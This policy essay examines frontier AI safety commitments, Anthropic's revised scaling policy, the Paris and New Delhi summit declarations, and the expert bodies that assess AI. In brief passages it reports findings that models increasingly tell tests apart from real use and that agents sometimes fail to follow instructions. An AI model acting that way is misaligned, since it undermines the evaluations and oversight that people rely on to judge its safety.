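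The companies had both promised and delivered more. Four had a framework in September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). METR counted 12 in March 2025, a month after the deadline, and the number was the same in December 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the other eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not kept their promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies, including France's Mistral AI, that have published nothing that qualifies. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Ten of the original 16 signatories kept the promise.

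Publishing a framework was easier than meeting the other Seoul commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the 12 documents on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The study's criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, but several of its findings directly concern what the companies promised in Seoul.

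| Promise at Seoul | Finding in the 12 frameworks |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can assess whether a model has breached a threshold | Eight companies scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds |
| Trusted outsiders, including home governments, help define thresholds | Nearly all scored zero for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept |
| The company explains how it chose its thresholds | No company documented a process for setting the level of risk it accepts |
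| No development or release if risks stay above the threshold | The best four scored 50% for a clear policy on halting, and most of the others 25% or less |
| The company explains changes to its approach | Google DeepMind and xAI weakened several commitments without a clear explanation |

Some of the changes involved only a few words. One version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold at models that substantially speed up AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020–2024. The next version removed the example and the dates, which made it harder to show that a model had reached the threshold. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places in its framework.

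Low scores do not prove that companies behave badly, because the study covers only published documents and a company may do more in private than it promises in public. The study also acknowledges that low scores may be natural in a young field. But inexperience explains only part of the result, because a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most of the practices that would raise the scores, such as a board risk committee or an internal audit, have existed in banking and nuclear power for decades.

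Thresholds are harder to set. Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for some weapons risks, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Instead, it kept a list of worrying capabilities and shared it with a few organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute. That is a reasonable way to handle dangerous information, but the public cannot use a secret list to judge the company.

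In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) made a broader comparison, covering companies' practices as well as their frameworks. Anthropic again came first. xAI, Mistral and China's DeepSeek received failing grades, with Mistral last. Two of these three had signed the Seoul commitments.

Voluntary promises drew doubts from the start. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report that three of four major developers had not yet given Britain's safety institute the early access they had agreed to at Bletchley. The UK's technology department, asked by Computer Weekly whether voluntary commitments were enough, replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

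### Europe writes thresholds into law

The EU went further than the ministers had at Seoul. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply to developers whether or not they sign, and the Commission can fine them. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

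That chapter combines two kinds of threshold. The Act's compute figure normally decides which models the chapter covers, and each developer must then define risk tiers for its model. Under the rule METR quotes, the tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, possibly with other measures, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. A developer therefore always has a further tier to watch for.

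The developer still sets these thresholds and judges whether the risk is acceptable, as it does under the Seoul commitments. But it has to send its framework to the EU's AI Office, whose staff can question the framework. This is closer to how a reactor operator proposes limits to a regulator, although the AI Office does not have to approve a tier before the developer uses it.

California took another route in 2025 with its law SB 53. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that includes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes this as liability for breaking one's own stated commitments. The law makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives a company's lawyers a good reason to write "may" instead of "will". A minimum standard for the promises, as in the EU's rule on tiers, reduces that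 incentive.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, and others modelled theirs on it. The original version, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety work falls behind. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic issued a new version without that pledge.

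Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but such tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the highest security standards. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

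Anthropic also feared that if it paused while others carried on, less careful developers would take the lead. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, mentions another of the company's arguments. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a high threshold, because reaching one could force an expensive pause. The same problem arises whenever whoever sets a threshold also judges whether a model has crossed it.

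The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic keeps its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but stronger security against theft by states is now only a recommendation for the industry. In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. It had revised the policy four more times by version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

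The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered all such commitments worthless. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. He conceded that people could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise. A reader discussing Karnofsky's piece on the forum LessWrong objected that an earlier essay on such commitments had said developers would delay a model if necessary. The reader thought it odd to read into this an unstated exception for cases where others did not delay.

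Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept most of it. They think Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and later used its exception, or dropped it openly, and they prefer the last option. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their promises without adding new reports. They also think a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that conceding in a report that the risk is too high will not have the same effect.

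When Anthropic signed the Seoul pledge in May 2024, its policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In version 2.0, that October, it widened this exception to cases where a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The Seoul pledge not to develop or deploy has no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic's policy therefore stopped matching the pledge five months after Seoul, and the 2026 version made the existing gap obvious.

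However, the companies had allowed themselves to change course by writing at Seoul that their approaches "may evolve" and that they would publicly explain any changes. Anthropic explained its change at length, which Google DeepMind and xAI had not done for their quieter changes. On a generous reading, then, Anthropic complied with the Seoul text while abandoning the promise that Bengio had singled out for praise.

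Google DeepMind and Meta also measure some risks against what other models can already do. If one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the rest drops too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. Both concerns are reasonable, and no company can resolve them by rewriting its own policies. A reactor operator can accept shutting down at its limit partly because the regulator holds other operators to theirs. Williams and Freund draw the natural conclusion that Anthropic, if it believes its own argument, should push harder for regulation than it has.

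## The Paris statement: what was left out and what replaced it

The Seoul ministers had hoped to have proposals for shared thresholds ready by the time governments met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, when the companies' safety frameworks had just fallen due. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains no such proposals. It also doesn't use the words "frontier", "testing", "evaluation", "threshold" or "catastrophic". The Bletchley Declaration uses all of these except "threshold", which the Seoul ministers added.

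The Paris statement leaves out ideas as well as the words usually used to express them. "Safety" appears four times, once in the name of the Bletchley summit, and is never tied to a specific task. "Risks" appears once, where the governments promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", which mostly means disinformation. The closest reference to testing is "audit", one of several subjects on which a new platform will offer technical assistance.

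The governments "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits but only "note" the voluntary commitments launched there. They did not ask how many companies had published the promised safety frameworks.

The G7 had told developers to secure their model weights, but the governments in Paris favoured "open AI models", whose weights anyone can download, provided the models comply with national rules. Open models appeal to countries that cannot afford to train their own, but they are much harder to withdraw if somebody later finds a dangerous capability.

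### Observatories in place of oversight

The governments offered four main things instead. Nine countries, including France, India, Germany, Kenya and Nigeria, founded a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to support shared data, models and computing power and help countries that have little of them. An observatory will study how much energy AI uses, and a network of other observatories will study AI's effects on jobs. The governments also renewed a commitment, made at the UN the previous year, to start a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

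The energy observatory involves the International Energy Agency (IEA), which is easy to confuse with the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate that several people had proposed as a model for governing AI. Industrialised countries founded the IEA in 1974, after the oil crisis. It is best known for energy statistics and forecasts, though it also requires its members to hold emergency oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. The governments in Paris used only its expertise in data. The IEA counts as a named precedent under the rule used here because the text cites it by name, but the governments wanted it as a partner rather than as a model for governing AI.

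The observatories on work are similar. Australia's industry department, DISR, describes their network as a voluntary platform for exchanging knowledge, building skills and holding discussions. The statement does not require companies to supply figures to any of these bodies, and it includes no checks on the figures they do supply and no consequences if those figures are bad.

The Paris observatories may well improve policy on power grids and retraining, but they cannot replace the testing and thresholds discussed at the earlier summits. Observation sometimes leads to firmer rules. European governments began monitoring acid rain jointly in the 1970s, and in 1985 many of them agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by 30%, partly because the measurements showed how much pollution crossed borders. But those governments had been measuring the pollution they later limited. An energy observatory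 could report how much electricity a company used to train a model, which would not show whether the model could help someone make a virus.

Nick Moës of The Future Society, a non-profit that had consulted experts and the public before the summit, called the energy observatory an "important step forward" and the platform "promising". He also asked for stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

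### A sentence that came and went

The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that EU governments discussed drafts of the statement on 14, 21 and 31 January and approved a final version on 6 February. The copy they received the next day, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), contains a sentence missing from the published text: "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance." In the published text, the governments instead "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums.

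The weaker wording already appears in a draft dated 30 January, which the AI policy newsletter Transformer obtained and printed in *Leaked*, so diplomats did not necessarily weaken the text in the last four days. The mapping sentence was either added after 30 January and then removed, or belonged to a parallel version. The EU's cover note mentions only "a minor update in the title", so the member states had probably endorsed the mapping sentence on 6 February and then found a different one in the published text on the 11th.

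The mapping did take place. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes the working group they chaired, in which 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil-society organisations met for seven months. The group mapped the subjects that need governing, and its rapporteurs then compiled a review of existing initiatives from declarations by the bodies running them. They decided not to publish the review because they had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to verify these declarations", and left it to the group's members and the UN for later use.

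That may be why the sentence disappeared, though the two chairmen do not make the connection. Their caution is understandable but seems excessive. The rapporteurs could have published the review with a warning, as the OECD does with companies' answers about the Hiroshima code, so that outsiders could look for errors and gaps.

The published text also has two footnotes that the EU's copy lacks. One lists the platform's nine founders. Italy is not among them. The Council of the European Union recorded that Italy had told the other EU governments there were not enough details to decide whether to join. The other footnote names a precedent for the proposed dialogues on AI governance, placing them "in line with the World Summit on the Information Society", two UN meetings in 2003 and 2005 at which governments, companies and campaigners discussed the internet. The standing body that came out of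 those meetings, the Internet Governance Forum, brings the same groups together every year but takes no binding decisions and has no oversight function.

France also presented the summit itself as AI's equivalent of the climate treaty's Conference of the Parties, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. The two events are similar in size and in the mix of people who attend. However, the climate conference consists of states that have joined a treaty requiring them to report their emissions, and the Paris signatories had no such treaty.

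### Why France and India widened the agenda

The organisers planned a broader summit from the start. The EU's note lists five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (which included safety), and global governance.

Singh and Verdier make the fullest case for this breadth. AI raises questions about security, ethics, competition, language, the environment, military use and other matters, and they think governments should agree on what needs governing before designing a system to do it. They add that governance need not mean regulation, since public infrastructure and open standards can matter as much as agreed texts. They also compare AI with telecommunications, which they think showed the need for worldwide action on openness and access. Because the main complaint about telephone networks is usually that they reach too few people, this comparison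 suggests widening access to AI, whereas a comparison with uranium suggests keeping it from certain people.

Ursula von der Leyen gave a simpler reason in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025). She said earlier summits had laid the groundwork for safety and this one was "focused on action". Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for France, was more dismissive. She had recently called catastrophic risks "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them.

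France also wanted investors. *The Paris Summit*, a commentary from the Brussels think-tank EPC, reports that President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure the day before the summit opened. Euronews (2025) reported that France had made clear it was open for business. Macron still argued that rules were needed so that people would trust AI and not reject it as unreliable, according to Hallam (2025) in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. That is a reason for regulating ordinary products, and it gives much less attention to harm that might be rare but enormous.

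### The British and American refusals

The list of signatories that the French president's office published on 11 February has 58 countries, but Estonia appears twice, so the correct count for that date is 57. China signed, as did 15 organisations, including the UN, the OECD and Hugging Face. No developer of frontier models is on the list. Six of the 28 countries that had agreed the Bletchley Declaration were missing. Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, names them as Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, the Philippines, the United Kingdom and the United States.

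The UK government said the text did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" or deal adequately with harder questions about national security. Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated both reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July, and pointed out that Britain had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. The prime minister's office also denied that it was following Washington, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*.

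This is a fair description of the text. The statement never mentions national security, and a footnote limits it to civil uses of AI. But the same footnote says the earlier summits also took that approach, and Britain had hosted one and co-hosted the other. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the statement the government would disagree with. UKAI, a trade association for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal for reasons the government had not given. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, it had doubts about reconciling environmental responsibility with the industry's need for energy, and it wanted to keep working closely with American partners.

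The Law Gazette reported that the United States declined to give its reasons. The best guide to them is the speech its vice president gave that morning. In *Remarks*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", insisted that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and attacked two EU laws, on online content and on data protection. He complained that friendly countries were driving reliable power off their grids.

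Most of Vance's objections do not apply to the statement, which regulates nobody and cites neither EU law. His position is even close to the statement's on jobs and competition. He wanted AI to help workers and not to entrench large incumbents, and the governments in Paris wanted good work and less market concentration. The remaining disagreement is over wording. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* mentions reports that American officials objected to phrases such as "sustainable and inclusive AI". Transformer had predicted before the summit that these words would be a problem for the Trump administration. France did not get the American signature even though the text left out testing and thresholds.

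### What the critics wanted, and the replies

Safety researchers thought the statement was a serious failure. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called its silence on catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", quoted in Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Herbie Bradley, formerly of Britain's AI Safety Institute, objected that it contained nothing concrete about technical research or government testing. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, said in *AI regulation takes backseat at Paris summit* that it "almost felt like they were trying to undo Bletchley". His institute had urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

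These critics disagreed with Vance about nearly everything, yet some of them also recommended refusing to sign. When a government refuses to sign a weak text, the public cannot tell from that alone whether it wanted more safety or less. Britain, which said it wanted more clarity about security, had to explain for months that it was not simply copying the United States.

In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats towards human rights, sustainability and work. They added that demands for safety regulation often come from large companies that would benefit if new rules kept smaller rivals out. That suspicion is reasonable when a company proposes a costly licence, but it is a poor argument against having governments test the large companies' own models, which was missing in Paris. They also criticised the summit, blaming the leading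 democracies for failing to agree on a common approach.

Work on AI safety continued at the summit even though the statement did not reflect it. DISR reports that the "Trust in AI" track dealt with the network of safety institutes, the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley and the companies' safety commitments, and the network held its second meeting there. Transformer complained that the organisers had pushed the scientific report into a side event while company executives had the main stage. Both accounts are probably accurate, since officials can keep running a programme that their leaders no longer want to talk about.

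The critics also overstated the loss, since neither Bletchley nor Seoul had obliged any government to test a model or set a threshold. The Paris statement dropped a shared admission, signed by the countries where the models come from, that such work was necessary. Although that admission had never been binding, leaving it out mattered because a testing institute can cite it when asking for a budget or for access to a model. A sentence on testing would have fit easily in a text that also covered the job market, linguistic diversity and the next four conferences.

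### New Delhi, a year later

India hosted the next summit in February 2026. The declaration agreed by the AI Impact Summit (2026) also lacks the five words missing from the Paris statement, and it no longer includes "safety" or "risk".

| Subject | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier, testing, evaluation, threshold, catastrophic | None of these words | None of these words |
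| "Safety" | Four times | Never |
| "Risk" or "risks" | Once | Never |
| "Voluntary" | Once | Ten times |
| Bletchley and Seoul | Commended | Not mentioned |
| Expert assessment of AI | Commitment to start a UN panel | Not mentioned |
| Work | Network of observatories | Voluntary principles and a handbook on training |
| Energy | Observatory with the IEA | Voluntary principles and a handbook on infrastructure |

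The paragraph on science covers using AI to do research, not assessing what AI can do. The "Secure and Trusted AI" section comes closest to the old agenda. In it, the governments recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", along with a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. A country could find a useful test in the commons, but no one has to run it. The draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, is nearly identical to the final text, so negotiators did not remove stronger language at the last minute.

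Many more governments signed the New Delhi Declaration. India counted 88 signatories on 21 February and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026). Two of the 91 are organisations, the EU and a UN fund for agriculture. The United States and the United Kingdom signed, as did China, Russia and Iran. Of the countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Turkey did not sign.

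The United States and Britain both refused to sign in Paris but signed the New Delhi declaration a year later. That declaration omits the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" and refers instead to "energy efficient" AI and respect for "national sovereignty". This is consistent with reports about what American officials had disliked, although it does not prove them right. Britain's position is harder to defend. It rejected the Paris statement as too vague about global governance and national security, then signed a text that contains neither phrase. British ministers may have stopped expecting such declarations to deal with hard questions. But they made the same choice as the United States both times, and their stated reasons explain only the refusal in Paris.

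The terms "frontier" and "evaluation" returned in New Delhi, in a separate text for companies and with a different purpose. Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* reported that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to IAPP's *Notes from Asia-Pacific region*, they agreed to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI, which should help governments follow its effects on jobs, and to strengthen "multilingual and contextual evaluations". Such an evaluation might check whether a chatbot gives a farmer correct advice in Marathi. It could also reveal safeguards that work in English but fail in other languages. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) headed its account "A pair of safety commitments", which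 gives the text too much credit, because the companies set no level of danger at which they would withhold a model.

Testing and thresholds appear in the texts from Bletchley and Seoul, which Britain hosted or co-hosted, but not in those from Paris and New Delhi, which India co-hosted or hosted, so Paris was not an exception. The choice of host may not explain all of the difference, because the American government also changed between Seoul and Paris, and four summits are too few to separate the two effects. The wider guest list probably mattered as well. Most of the countries that signed in New Delhi have no frontier developer whose models they could test, and their pressing problem is getting models, chips and trained people at all.

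Switzerland will host the next summit. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie India collection, Singh treats the shift from existential risk at Bletchley to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi as an open question for the new hosts. Switzerland endorsed both declarations, so its record offers few clues.

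## Scientific assessment: from the climate model to two expert bodies

In Paris, governments left testing and thresholds out of their statement but kept scientific assessment, meaning periodic expert reports that inform governments without telling them what to do. Its model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). By July 2026, AI had two counterparts: the International AI Safety Report, which began at Bletchley, and a panel of 40 experts at the United Nations.

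### From a speech to the summit texts

In 2018 Emmanuel Macron and Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. Their proposal became the Global Partnership on AI, which ran research projects but never issued regular assessments of the whole field. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that AI needed a body like the IPCC. A month later Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, argued for one in the Financial Times.

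A week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that governments should "take inspiration" from the IPCC. He proposed that the countries and organisations attending nominate experts to write a "State of AI Science report". On 2 November he announced that every country present had promised to nominate experts and that Yoshua Bengio would chair the first report, and he again credited the IPCC. The borrowing can be traced through these two speeches, although no summit text mentions the IPCC.

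In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments set the aim of a shared "scientific and evidence-based understanding" of AI's risks. They did not mention the report, which Sunak announced separately.

Bengio's team published an interim edition four days before the Seoul summit. In the summit's ministerial statement, governments "note" its publication, which commits them to nothing, and more firmly "resolve to work together to advance future evidence-based reports on AI risk". The smaller group of leaders went further in the annex that the UK government published. They intended to use assessments such as this one "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". No other sentence in the summit texts connects expert findings to policy so directly, though "where appropriate" leaves each government to decide when to make that connection.

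The first full edition came out 12 days before the Paris summit, but the governments there did not mention it. They reaffirmed a commitment to start an "Independent International Scientific Panel on AI" at the UN, and to align governance efforts while "avoiding duplication". A year later, in New Delhi, they mentioned neither body.

### How the climate panel works

The UN's weather and environment agencies founded the IPCC in 1988. Its 195 member governments control the first and last stages of each report, and scientists control most of the work in between.

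1. Governments commission a report and approve its outline.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts. A bureau of scientists, elected by the governments, chooses the authors. The 2021 volume on physical science had 234.
3. The authors assess published research and write a draft. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. The 2021 volume attracted more than 78,000 comments, and the authors had to respond to each one.
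4. Government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line and must agree on every sentence. The authors attend, and they can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters.

Approval makes it awkward for governments to dispute the findings afterwards. In 2021 every delegation, including those of the large oil exporters, agreed that human influence has unequivocally warmed the planet. But approval gives governments a chance to remove what they dislike. When approving one summary in 2014, they cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, partly because some delegations worried about how others would use the grouping in treaty talks. The figures remained only in the full report, which few ministers read.

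### What the AI bodies copied and what they left out

| Step | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Two UN agencies, 1988 | Countries at Bletchley, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Subject | Climate science, effects and responses | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI, except military AI |
| Choice of experts | Elected bureau, from nominations | The chair recruits writers, and governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes members, and the General Assembly appoints them |
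| Review | Experts, then experts and governments | Advisers and outside experts | No set procedure in the founding resolution |
| Approval of wording | Governments, line by line | None | None |
| Usual interval | Five to seven years | About a year, with short updates | A year, with thematic briefs |

Both AI bodies adopted the IPCC's practice of not prescribing policy. The UN panel's founding resolution calls for a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report, and the IPCC describes its own work in nearly the same words. The Safety Report "does not make specific policy recommendations", according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

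Both bodies dropped government approval. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes a panel of advisers, with one representative nominated by each of 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The advisers could comment, but the experts had "full discretion" over the content. The UN panel's co-chairs may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views, but governments cannot amend a finding. The United Nations' *FAQ* states that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

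In May 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* proposed that an advisory council review the annual report and add footnotes, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. A government could then have recorded its objection to a sentence without deleting it. The General Assembly did not include this step in the resolution.

Leaving out government approval was probably right for AI. Under the IPCC's procedure, the United States and China would have had to agree, sentence by sentence, on claims about their own leading companies, and either could have held up the summary. As a result, however, no government has accepted the findings as its own. France had promised at Bletchley to nominate an expert, yet its summit organiser, Anne Bouverot, could still dismiss catastrophic risks. If France had approved a summary that discussed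 such risks, she would at least have had to explain why her government had changed its mind.

### The Safety Report from 2024 to 2026

Britain commissioned Bengio to chair the *International AI Safety Report*, according to the UK government's page on the report, and the secretariat sits in Britain's AI Security Institute. About 75 experts contributed to the interim edition of May 2024 and 96 to the first full edition of January 2025. They sorted the dangers of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and wider effects on society such as job losses, and recorded sharp disagreement about how fast capabilities would grow.

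The first full edition also described an "evidence dilemma". If governments act before they have good evidence, their measures may prove useless or harmful, but if they wait, a danger may arrive before they are ready. The edition did not say which error is worse, so ministers who wanted to act early and those who wanted to wait could both cite it.

The second edition, which had more than 100 contributors, appeared on 3 February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes the report as organised around a few central questions, beginning with what general-purpose AI can do now and how that might change.

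The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI models had continued to improve, especially in mathematics, coding and autonomous work. It reported that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It also found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes the tests that governments had promoted at Bletchley less reliable.

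### The UN panel and its first report

UN member states committed to creating a panel in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement of September 2024. The panel is to be multidisciplinary, with balanced geographic representation, and produce "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments". A UN advisory group had recommended such a panel shortly before, citing the IPCC and a UN committee on radiation as precedents, so this borrowing can be traced too.

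The UN General Assembly set out the details in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution it adopted without a vote on 26 August. The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

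More than 2,600 people applied. The Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. It concluded that AI capabilities were advancing faster than anyone could measure or govern them. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, had risen from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes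 do not.

It also discussed at length who controls the technology and who can use it. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. Most governments, including many rich ones, lacked the staff to assess a frontier model. The panel described how machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

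The panel acknowledged limits to what it could tell governments. Employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect, and the panel drew no general conclusion about jobs. It wrote that AI was lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons but that the extent of the danger remained poorly understood. Military AI was outside its mandate.

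The panel itself compared AI safety testing with older regimes. It observed that AI has no rigorous independent assessment like those in the pharmaceutical and aeronautical industries, so confidence in a model's safety depends largely on the developer's goodwill.

#### Doubts about its independence

A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, asked how readers could know that neither companies nor states had influenced the panel. The panel's donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, but it did not publish the amounts, any conditions, or its members' declarations of interest. Tucker and colleagues found no evidence of capture and did not doubt the members' integrity, but they wanted outsiders to be able to check the panel's independence.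 They preferred a searchable public record for each member, like that of the European Medicines Agency. This standard is stricter than the IPCC's, which keeps declarations confidential and has a committee review them.

They also doubted whether the panel's text was free of state influence. Neither the resolution nor the UN's FAQ gives governments a say over the wording, which largely resolves this doubt. But the General Assembly may decide at a review in its 2027–28 session whether the panel continues, so members who want it to continue have some reason not to offend the governments that will vote.

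A related concern is that the panel's secretariat belongs to a UN office with its own policy agenda, as Tucker and colleagues point out. The panel described a UN-based forum for talks between developers, governments and scientists as "one promising option". This comes close to a recommendation, and it favours the organisation that created the panel. However, the staff who helped to edit the report answered to the panel on its content.

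The criticism about evidence will be the hardest to answer. The panel warned that developers design most safety evaluations of their own models, but according to Tucker and colleagues, it then based many of its own claims about capabilities on data from developers or people close to them. It had little choice, because its mandate is to synthesise existing research. Climate scientists can use decades of temperature records from public weather services and satellites, but much of the equivalent data on frontier models belongs to the companies that build them. Better rules for choosing panel members would therefore not solve the problem, and a law giving public institutes access to the models would do more.

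### Can an annual report keep up?

AI changes much faster than the climate, which is an obvious objection to copying the IPCC. The UN panel cited research showing that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. At those rates, task length grows by a factor of three to eight in the year between two editions. Over a seven-year IPCC cycle, even the slower rate would mean 12 doublings, a factor of about 4,000.

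The Safety Report has already had this problem. Work on its first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done far better than earlier models on several difficult reasoning tests, and Bengio had to add a note about the results before publication in January.

Bengio's team responded with shorter updates, one on capabilities in October 2025 and another on safeguards in November. Bengio explained that a single yearly report could not keep pace. The UN panel may issue thematic briefs whenever it thinks they are needed, and it has suggested child safety and the environment as subjects. The earlier Oxford proposal went further, calling for reports every six months and allowing working groups to publish preliminary drafts before the wider committee had finished with them.

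Short updates partly answer the objection because they can report a new test result within weeks, but they give reviewers less time to find mistakes. The UN panel produced its first report in about three months, much less time than the IPCC would have spent on review alone, and left wider consultation with outside experts until afterwards.

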